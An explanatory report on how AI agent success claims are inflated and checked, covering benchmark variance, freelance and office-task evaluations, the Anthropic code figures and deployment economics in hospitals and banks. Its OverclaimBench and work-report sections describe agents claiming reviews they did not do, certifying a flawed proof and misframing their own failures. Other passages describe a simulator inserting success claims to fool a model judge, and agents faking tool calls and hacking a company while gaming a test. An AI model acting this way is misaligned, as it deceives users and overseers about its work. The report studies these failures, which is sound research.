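Luck alone can be worth a lot. If the shop's agent truly resolves 70 percent of requests, and the supplier tests it on ten fresh batches of 50 requests, the best batch will typically show about 80 percent. Nothing in that batch's log is false. The supplier can avoid the problem by naming the version, the scaffold and the number of runs before the test begins, or by publishing all ten results. (How many runs a claim needs depends on how low a failure rate it asserts.)

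### Work that a client would accept

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from jobs that people had already paid for, which avoids several of these problems. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index contains 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Only ten projects are public, which makes it harder to train AI models on the rest.

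An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three human reviewers compare each result with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results, from July 2026, as 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 (38 of the 240 projects), 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. If the projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly lie between about 12 and 21 percent.

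The Fable 5 figure has already changed once. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), reported a rate of 16.1 percent based on only 218 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the test. Even if the model had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent, still well above the others.

The Center also tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI agent that opens both sets of files and judges them as a client would. The team adjusted this judge until its overall pass rate matched the human one for four earlier models, then applied it to two new ones:

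| Models | Human reviewers | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge put the models in roughly the right order but overstated the newer models' performance by a factor of two to three. One project, in which a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, shows how a judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture instead of rendering the model. A reviewer who opens the 3D file sees the problem at once, but current agents still struggle with 3D software, so an automated judge can miss it. A developer who calibrates a judge on last year's agents and uses it to score this year's could therefore publish inflated figures in good faith.

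An agent with a low automation rate may still be useful on the projects it didn't fully automate, since a professional might finish its draft in an hour. The index excludes work that involves talking to clients, so it doesn't cover the furniture shop's agent. Agents in the index did not succeed less often on projects that took people longer, so METR's time horizon, which is measured on software tasks, gives little idea of which architecture or animation jobs an agent can finish.

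### Epoch AI's own tasks

In a smaller test in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing a chart or planning a research project. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

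A partial-credit score of 65 percent does not mean that an agent completed 65 percent of the tasks. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected all of the scored work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test. A checklist could give that report credit for its structure, charts and clear prose even though it would lead readers to a false conclusion. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but a supplier who calls it a "success rate" overstates what a buyer can use.

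Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. So a model can top the benchmarks and still fall short on a particular employer's work, which is a reason for the furniture shop to try any agent on the shop's own refunds.

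These are the habits and standards of one research group, and a handful of tasks can't represent office work in general. The graders also wrote the standard. But they had no product to sell, and they knew what a good answer looked like because the tasks were part of their jobs.

### When outside tests understate an agent

Developers can fairly complain that some outside testers used their agent badly. The Princeton team found examples in its own work. Its scaffold for GAIA lacked a software component needed to read Excel files, so agents failed every task that included one. The agents could also open files in some folders but not write to them. An outside tester who published those failures as limits of the model would have been wrong, and the developer could have shown why.

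The Remote Labor Index has tried to answer this complaint. Its early tests allowed $30 of computing per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety raised that to $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and allowed up to 24 hours. It ran each model in a leading commercial scaffold for its family and added a second agent that criticises the work until it accepts it or the budget runs out. The Center changed the models and the set-up together, so its results don't show how much of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent came from each. The earlier agents might have done better with the new set-up.

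Outside results also go out of date quickly. When the best score rises sixfold in less than a year, existing results are a poor guide to a product that came out last month, and the index's leaderboard has no result yet for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Some tests drop tasks that agents have mastered. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The removal makes the test more informative about the remaining tasks but lowers the average score.

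Outside testers also make mistakes in grading and documentation. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that in a recent round of benchmark reviews, Epoch AI verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four. Epoch AI's catalogue page for the freelance test, *Remote Labor Index*, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

The gap between a developer's score and an outside score is therefore not a safe measure of claim inflation. OpenAI's 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra and the index's 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5 come from different models, tasks and graders. An outside evaluator can at least remove one ground for dispute by agreeing on the set-up with the developer beforehand.

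The complaint has less force against a gap within one test. In AgentSWE, the same finished agent produced the scores on both the visible examples and the unseen cases, so a weak model or scaffold can't easily explain the difference. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt all ten new agents with a time limit two and a half times as long for each case and stricter instructions about how the agent should run. No execution ran out of time, but the agents still averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases.

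A buyer may also care more about how an agent performs in an ordinary set-up than in the best one. If an agent needs a $150 budget and a second agent to check its work, the furniture shop should either count both in the price or judge the agent by how it performs without them.

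## Can an agent's own account of its work serve as evidence?

Human reviewers and repeated runs are expensive, so models now produce much of the evidence about agents. An agent reports what it did when it finishes a job, and another model may grade the work, as in AgentStripes, where copies of a language model rated every project. Companies also turn model ratings into statistics. Anthropic (2026), for example, studies how people use its Claude models by asking Claude questions about conversation transcripts, such as how much autonomy the user gave it and whether it succeeded.

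All of this saves labour, but it misleads if models tend to present unfinished work as finished. Suppose the furniture shop's agent is given 200 return requests to review overnight and reports in the morning that it has "reviewed them all". The shop can accept that report, or it can check the agent's log and count how many requests it reviewed.

### Comparing the report with the log

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured overclaiming in 1,140 reviews in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a folder of files and asks for a one-page brief that includes how the agent scoped its review. The five scenarios are a security audit (100 files), a cloud infrastructure check (100), a release decision for a payments service (221), a review of mathematical proofs (240) and a work plan based on a software team's backlog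 (519). Each folder contains one to four planted defects, such as a billing service that stores full card numbers.

The team tested 12 models, 20 times per scenario. Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios. Each proprietary model could take in the files at once, so those agents had no need to skip any for lack of room.

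A program then went through each log. It counted a file as "touched" if the agent's tools had returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. This is generous, since one line of a long file is enough. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent. Their reports on those runs divide as follows:

| How the report treated the gap | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
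|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% |
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

In 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs, the agent's account was misleading because it made a false claim or didn't mention a gap. The rate ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. Agents can also disclose what they haven't read. Claude Opus 5 once reported reading 74 of the proofs line by line and called a large unread batch "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

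The measure only compares two records, so it doesn't require a judgment about intent. An agent may have lost track of what it opened, or it may have learned in training to end every report with an assurance, but the result is the same for a user who relies on the report. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the brief reaches the right conclusion.

The remedy depends on the cause. Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training rewards reports that look complete because a grader who sees only the final message can't tell finished work from claimed work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

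### Missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, whereas agents that touched every file missed 32.4 percent. The ratio, about 1.8, is rough because it pools scenarios whose defects were not equally easy to find.

Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more defects, 76.8 percent, partly because many of those runs came from the difficult proof review. So agents miss defects because of unread text, not because of the false claim. They reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8 percent of the time otherwise. Disclosure helps the reader, who can send someone to look at the unread proofs.

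It is easier to show from a log that a report is false than that a review was careful. Of the runs that accessed every file, 17.8 percent read less than half of the lines. When the team gave a model a single faulty proof and nothing else, in some runs the model restated the bad step in corrected form, certified the proof, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line.

### Reviews by several agents

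Smyth and colleagues also tested whether it helps to divide the work among subagents, additional agents that each do part of a job. They either required or prohibited subagents in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
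| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

A buyer who requires subagents therefore gets more thorough reviews and fewer misleading ones, but can expect almost no warning when a review is incomplete. This may be because the lead agent often has only its subagents' reports to work from. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

The rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, which they designed to require thoroughness because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested.

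### Reports from ordinary work

The figure from real use is lower, though it counts a different unit. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from developers' actual sessions and found that 162 (37 percent) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support.

Many such claims accompany real work. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done", leaving the request it was supposed to update unchanged. Every logged action had taken place, and counting the files it opened would not have revealed the error. Sorting out a disputed claim took a median of three further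 messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time, but one case in ten took more than half an hour.

### Can another model do the checking?

OverclaimBench itself depends partly on a model grader. A program counted the files, but Claude Opus 4.8 classified each incomplete report as claiming full coverage, omitting the gap or disclosing it. Smyth and colleagues ran the grader eight times on all 774 reports, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1 percent of them. This shows that the grader is consistent but not that it is accurate, since it can misclassify a report the same way eight times. Most of the disagreements were between false claims and omissions, which both count as misleading, so they hardly affect the 80.4 percent figure.

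Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the records behind it, asked it to find unfaithful claims, and compared its answers with human annotations of 2,356 claims. It caught 60 percent of the claims the annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 79 percent of its flags were correct. They then built a detector on the same model, adding guidance based on the kinds of false claim they had already catalogued. The detector caught 87 percent, and 91 percent of its flags were correct.

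Guidance evidently matters a great deal. A company that asks a strong model to check its agents' reports without guidance could miss four false claims in ten. The better result may somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the same team wrote the catalogue, built the detector and annotated the claims, although it evaluated the detector on separate sessions.

A model that does a task well may still be bad at checking it. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, found that models with near-perfect scores for writing code struggle to find subtle bugs. A model's assurances can also sway its grader. Yang and colleagues cite a simulator that learned to insert claims of success into its output, which raised its scores from a model judge without making it more accurate. But in another experiment they cite, persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons.

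There is less evidence that models favour their own work. In Epoch AI's small November test, models preferred their own output to better human work. Yang and colleagues mention an assistant that began adding notes to its answers calling them helpful or perfect, until its developers introduced a rule against it. Such a bias would do the most damage where a company uses a model to rate work done by the same model or a closely related one.

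### Over 90 percent of Anthropic's code

Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to a stock-market filing by the company. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported both figures in a brief, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

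The percentage covers code added in one month. A headline like LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude", could make readers think it covers all the code in the product. The figure also doesn't measure how independently Claude worked, because an engineer who dictates every function and one who hands over a week's work could both have Claude write 90 percent of their code. Nor does it measure how much the engineers corrected, or how much of the code was still in use a month later.

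Code volume is also a weak measure of progress. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Tom's Hardware noted that the company itself called lines of code a poor proxy and said the figure almost certainly overstated the real gain. Anthropic's August risk report estimated that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

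Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who modelled the eightfold figure in a personal capacity, considered what happens when other work is the bottleneck. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and each project needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double the number of finished projects, and so the amount of code. A 45-fold rise means something else has changed too. Perhaps the other work also became faster, or engineers now write far more code for each useful result, for example by trying many ideas they later drop.

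### 26 percent of Anthropic's research

The other figure is more ambitious because it concerns who does the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses ratings from the company's own models to estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026. According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. Claude "collaborates" on about 90 percent of the work, doing large parts of it under close human direction. The 90 percent presumably includes the 26 percent, since the two add up to more than 100.

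The estimate depends on how the company weights the work. A quarter of all tasks could be much less than a quarter of the hours, or of the decisions that determine where the research goes. It also depends on the grader's mistakes:

reported share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

If the grader recognises 90 percent of the work that Claude led and wrongly counts 10 percent of the rest as Claude's, a reported share of 26 percent corresponds to a true share of 20 percent. If it wrongly counts 20 percent of the rest, the true share is about 9 percent. These error rates are invented, but Anthropic's February figure of practically zero is evidence against a high false-alarm rate, since a grader prone to false alarms could hardly have produced it. This is somewhat reassuring, provided that the grader and the style of agents' reports stayed much the same for six months.

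Surveying staff instead of asking the model wouldn't provide conclusive evidence either. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that an internal survey on model use gave little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

### What an outside check would need

To check the code figure, an outsider would need the company's definition of a contribution and a random sample of changes from its version-control system. They could then determine how much of each change came from Claude, what instructions it was given, what engineers altered and whether the code was still in use some months later.

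The research figure needs more judgement. People with no stake in the result could rate a random sample of tasks from the full logs, without seeing the model's ratings or relying on the agents' summaries. They would also have to interview staff, because an engineer may choose the direction in a meeting that isn't logged. Publishing how often the raters agreed with one another and with the model would give outsiders the error rates the formula requires.

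Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several organisations to monitor these measures. METR has already done an outside assessment, but it addressed a different question. METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed employees and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). That makes a large contribution from AI more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the 90 percent or the 26. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't rework the estimate.

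The checker would also need logs that the agents could not alter. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

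## How does an overstated claim turn into a bad deployment decision?

An overstated success rate does the most harm when an agent's true rate is too low to justify deploying it but the claimed rate is high enough.

### The break-even rate

Suppose the furniture shop saves €1 of staff time whenever its agent handles a refund correctly and loses €20 whenever the agent gets one wrong. If the agent is right with probability *p*, the average result per refund is:

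average gain = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 20

This is positive only if *p* is above 20/21, or 95.2 percent. The supplier claims 98 percent, which would earn the shop an average of €0.58 per refund, so the shop deploys the agent. If the true rate is 90 percent, the shop instead loses an average of €1.10 per refund, or about €1,100 over 1,000 refunds.

The same overstatement might do little damage where mistakes cost less. If a wrong refund cost only €5, the break-even rate would be 83.3 percent. The shop would still gain €0.40 per refund from an agent that is right 90 percent of the time, though it had expected €0.88.

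A buyer can therefore make a bad decision even when the success rate is accurate, by underestimating the harm an error can do. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs made that comparison, but its inspector general found the chatbots drafting clinical notes without the safeguards for high-impact uses. A mistake in a patient's record can do far more harm than a poor search result.

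The shop can make errors cheaper by paying someone to check each refund before the money leaves. Suppose a check costs €0.40, and a mistake the reviewer catches costs €1 to put right instead of €20. The results then depend on how many mistakes the reviewer catches:

| Arrangement | Break-even rate | Average gain at the claimed 98% | Average gain at the true 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 95.2% | €0.58 | −€1.10 |
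| Reviewer catches 9 errors in 10 | 84.6% | €0.52 | €0.21 |
| Reviewer catches 3 errors in 10 | 96.1% | €0.29 | −€0.93 |

A careful reviewer makes the agent worth using at its true rate. But a shop that believes the claimed 98 percent rate has reason to deploy the agent without one, because the checks would appear to lower its gain from €0.58 to €0.52. An inattentive reviewer raises the break-even rate above 95.2 percent, because the shop pays for every check and most mistakes still get through.

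### Choosing the highest claim

A buyer who compares several suppliers and picks the highest figure will tend to pick an overstated one, even if every supplier is honest. Imagine five suppliers whose agents all have a true success rate of 90 percent. Each tests its agent once on 100 requests and reports the result. Some will score higher by luck, and the best of the five scores will average about 93 percent. With 20 suppliers, the best score will average about 95 percent. That is roughly the shop's break-even rate, but with a true rate of 90 percent, any of these agents would lose the shop money.

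Economists call this the winner's curse. It gets worse when suppliers also exaggerate to different degrees. If exaggeration varies among suppliers as much as quality does, and the two are unrelated, then on average half of a supplier's advertised lead comes from a better agent and half from more exaggeration. Choosing the highest claim is still better than choosing at random, but the shop should expect the winner to fall short of its advertised figure. If all the suppliers exaggerated by the same amount, the shop would still choose the best agent but overestimate how good it was.

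The shop can correct for this by setting a pass mark and then testing the winner on fresh refunds, because the luck in the first score won't carry over to the second. If it retests all 20 and again quotes the best score, the problem returns.

A direct test of the winner's curse in AI purchasing would compare the claims and actual performance of winning and losing bidders. The cases below don't allow that comparison, but one shows how a large buyer weighed its vendors' claims.

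### Ontario's medical scribes

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, invited bids for AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and draft the doctor's notes, and approved 20 vendors. Eleven had supplied no third-party audit reports or security certification, and five had left out required risk and privacy assessments, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, notes that the process relied heavily on vendors' own claims and did not require live demonstrations.

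Evaluators tried the 20 products on two simulated appointments, and all of them had some fault. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. But Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that the accuracy of the notes counted for only 4 percent of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 30 percent.

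In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, doctors considered the reliance on unverified self-reports a more important finding than the invented facts. Health-care consultant Will Falk objected that the tests were several years old and that newer scribes are better, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). Testing a scribe on two appointments can also show that it makes a certain kind of mistake, but not how often.

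Some doctors told the journalist Wendy Glauser that scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the notes. The value of this arrangement, shown in the second row of the shop's table, depends on how carefully busy doctors read the drafts. Tech Newsday reported no known cases of harm to patients. Supply Ontario agreed with four of the auditor's five recommendations to it and partly agreed with the other.

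### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals had a similar experience earlier with an older kind of AI. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

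*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent, yet it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Alerts could have helped most with patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, but the model found just 183 of them.

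Epic and the Michigan researchers got different results because they had defined sepsis differently, not because Epic had miscalculated. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from hospitals' billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and discarded scores the tool produced after a clinician had acted.

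The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, in which Epic's sepsis model appeared accurate when the researchers counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment. By then, their doctors already suspected sepsis and didn't need a warning. Epic had used 405,000 patient encounters to develop and validate the model, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but a large sample doesn't correct for counting predictions that come too late.

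The Michigan result doesn't apply everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. A hospital could learn how well the model worked for its own patients only by testing it on them, but many hospitals adopt such tools without doing so.

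### A claim that outsiders confirmed

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune to their own records, and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The original version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. Even when the researchers counted only warnings that came before clinicians ordered relevant tests or antibiotics, the new version's AUC was 0.80 to 0.90.

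The study supported the claim about accuracy but did not test whether the model saves lives. On Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, who made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases at each site. The model still produces many false alarms. A hospital would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

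Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested the new version of a sepsis prediction model without showing clinicians the scores before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 198,494 visits. At one setting, the model caught 82 percent of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 patients for each case found. The model is therefore worth using at that setting only if the benefit of finding one case early outweighs the burden of 7.7 needless evaluations.

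For the furniture shop, successes are worth little and errors are expensive. In this hospital example, catching a case may be worth a lot and a false alarm may do little harm, so a model can be useful even if nearly nine in ten of the patients it flags don't have sepsis. A hospital couldn't work that out from the AUC alone, which also varied from 0.85 to 0.94 across the three definitions of sepsis Dutta and colleagues tried.

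Hospitals were slow to abandon the original version, even after the Michigan study and the release of a better one. In August 2025, three years after the second version came out, more than 100 organisations still used the first, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### An error rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal, so a hospital needed to know how Pieces defined "critical" and "severe" to understand the claims.

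At least four major Texas hospitals used Pieces's product. After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General announced in September 2024 that the company's error-rate figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate. The settlement required no payment, but Pieces accepted a number of obligations, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). No court decided who was right, so the size of any overstatement remains unknown.

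Even a large overstatement might not have changed the decision to deploy. If a severe error cost 1,000 times as much as a correct summary saved, the product would save money overall until it made about one severe error in 1,000 summaries, nearly 100 times the advertised limit. The claim could more easily have affected how carefully staff checked the summaries. A hospital that produces 100,000 summaries and believes the claim expects less than one severe error, so it has little reason to pay for checking them.

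### Job cuts at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. The bank was acting on its own claim. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports the staff's account that calls were rising, the bank was offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed its decision, apologised and let the 45 workers keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

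The bot may have done what the bank claimed. If it handled 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more than before, staff would still have had 1,000 more to answer. The union says management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase would last for months. That would be a staffing mistake, which the bank could have made even with accurate figures for the bot. The union also accuses the bank of using AI as a cover for cutting costs, which the bank's explanation neither proves nor rules out.

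### When the claim is to blame

To separate the effect of a claim from other causes, imagine that the buyer had known the true figure and that everything else had stayed the same:

| Case | Would the true figure have changed the decision? | What else went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Probably, where hospitals wanted early warnings | Many hospitals did not run their own tests |
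| Ontario's scribes | Probably not, since evaluators had already seen errors | The scoring gave accuracy little weight |
| Pieces | Unknown, because the true rate is in dispute | Hospitals had little reason to check such a low rate |
| Commonwealth Bank | Probably not, if the bot did handle the calls | The bank misjudged demand and, the union says, wanted to cut costs |

Only the Epic case is good evidence that an overstated figure led buyers to make a decision they would otherwise have avoided, though the hospitals could have tested the model first. In the satellite programme, GAO could not determine how much of the delay was caused by overstated readiness.

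Even a tool that is as accurate as claimed can fail if a hospital integrates it poorly. Outsiders confirmed the accuracy of Epic's second version, but if a hospital sends every alert to a busy nurse, staff could still end up ignoring the alerts. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend silencing repeated alerts and planning in advance how staff will deal with false alarms.

For the same reason, the number of cancelled deployments is weak evidence of how many claims were false. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports a survey in which 74 percent of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deploying it. They could have done so because the agent performed worse than the supplier claimed, didn't work with their other software or cost too much.

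Some organisations lack the reliable data they need to decide whether to withdraw an agent. The US tax agency, the IRS, uses chatbots to answer taxpayers' questions. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that an inspector general found the agency's performance data on them unreliable. The agency therefore can't determine whether the chatbots work well, and an overstated claim about them could go unnoticed for years.

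### Readiness ratings by deployment leads

A buyer might do better with several measures than with a single success rate. Mehta (2025) combined five of them (cost, speed, task success, compliance with security and other policies, and reliability) into one score in *Beyond Accuracy* and tested it on six agents and 300 business tasks. Fifteen people who lead AI deployments at companies each looked at results from 40 tasks and rated the agents' readiness to deploy from 1 to 5.

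The composite score correlated with the 15 people's ratings at 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.41 for task success alone and 0.58 for task success combined with cost. So they cared about much more than accuracy, and they valued reliability most.

Mehta's abstract presents this as evidence that the composite "better predicts production success", but nobody put the six agents into production and recorded what happened. Naik and colleagues describe the same result more accurately, as agreement with the leads' readiness ratings. A score can match experts' opinions closely because it includes what they already consider important, so if they are wrong about what makes a deployment succeed, the score will be wrong in the same way.

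One expert preferred a reliable agent with a 70 percent success rate to an unpredictable and expensive one at 80 percent. At its prices, the shop would lose €5.30 per refund with the 70 percent agent and €3.20 with the other, not counting any difference in running costs. The expert could still be right if the 70 percent agent failed predictably, for example only on gift-card refunds, but showing that would require data from actual use.

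One agent in the study completed 70.3 percent of the tasks in a single run but reportedly succeeded eight times in a row on 72.8 percent, which is impossible on the same set of tasks. The repeated runs used a sample of 60 tasks, which may have been easier than the full set.

The hospitals that adopted the first Epic model had, in effect, judged it ready, but it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan. A composite score that matched their judgements perfectly would also have rated the model ready.

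## Which independent evidence requirements have curbed inflation in other fields?

Few buyers can run a study like the one that confirmed Epic's second sepsis model, so most depend on rules that make sellers produce better evidence. Governments have written such rules for factories, medicines, household appliances and defence contractors' cybersecurity. To tell whether a rule reduced claim inflation, researchers need independent measurements of the claimed quantity with and without the rule. They can rarely get these, but a group of economists did in the Indian state of Gujarat.

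### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to get an outside audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Under the original system, each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the price and paid.

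The court had foreseen some of the danger. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. Even so, by 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

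To check the auditors' reports, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent technical staff from engineering colleges to repeat the measurements, without warning, at a sample of factories under the old system. The auditors had reported 7 percent of factories above the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the college staff found 59 percent above it.

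The auditors' readings were also suspiciously concentrated just below the limit, with 73 percent falling between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with only 19 percent of the repeat measurements. Factories aiming for that range to save money on cleanup would not explain the difference, because the repeat measurements would then have landed there too. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had, as would happen if auditors wrote down safe-looking numbers for clean and dirty factories alike instead of taking samples.

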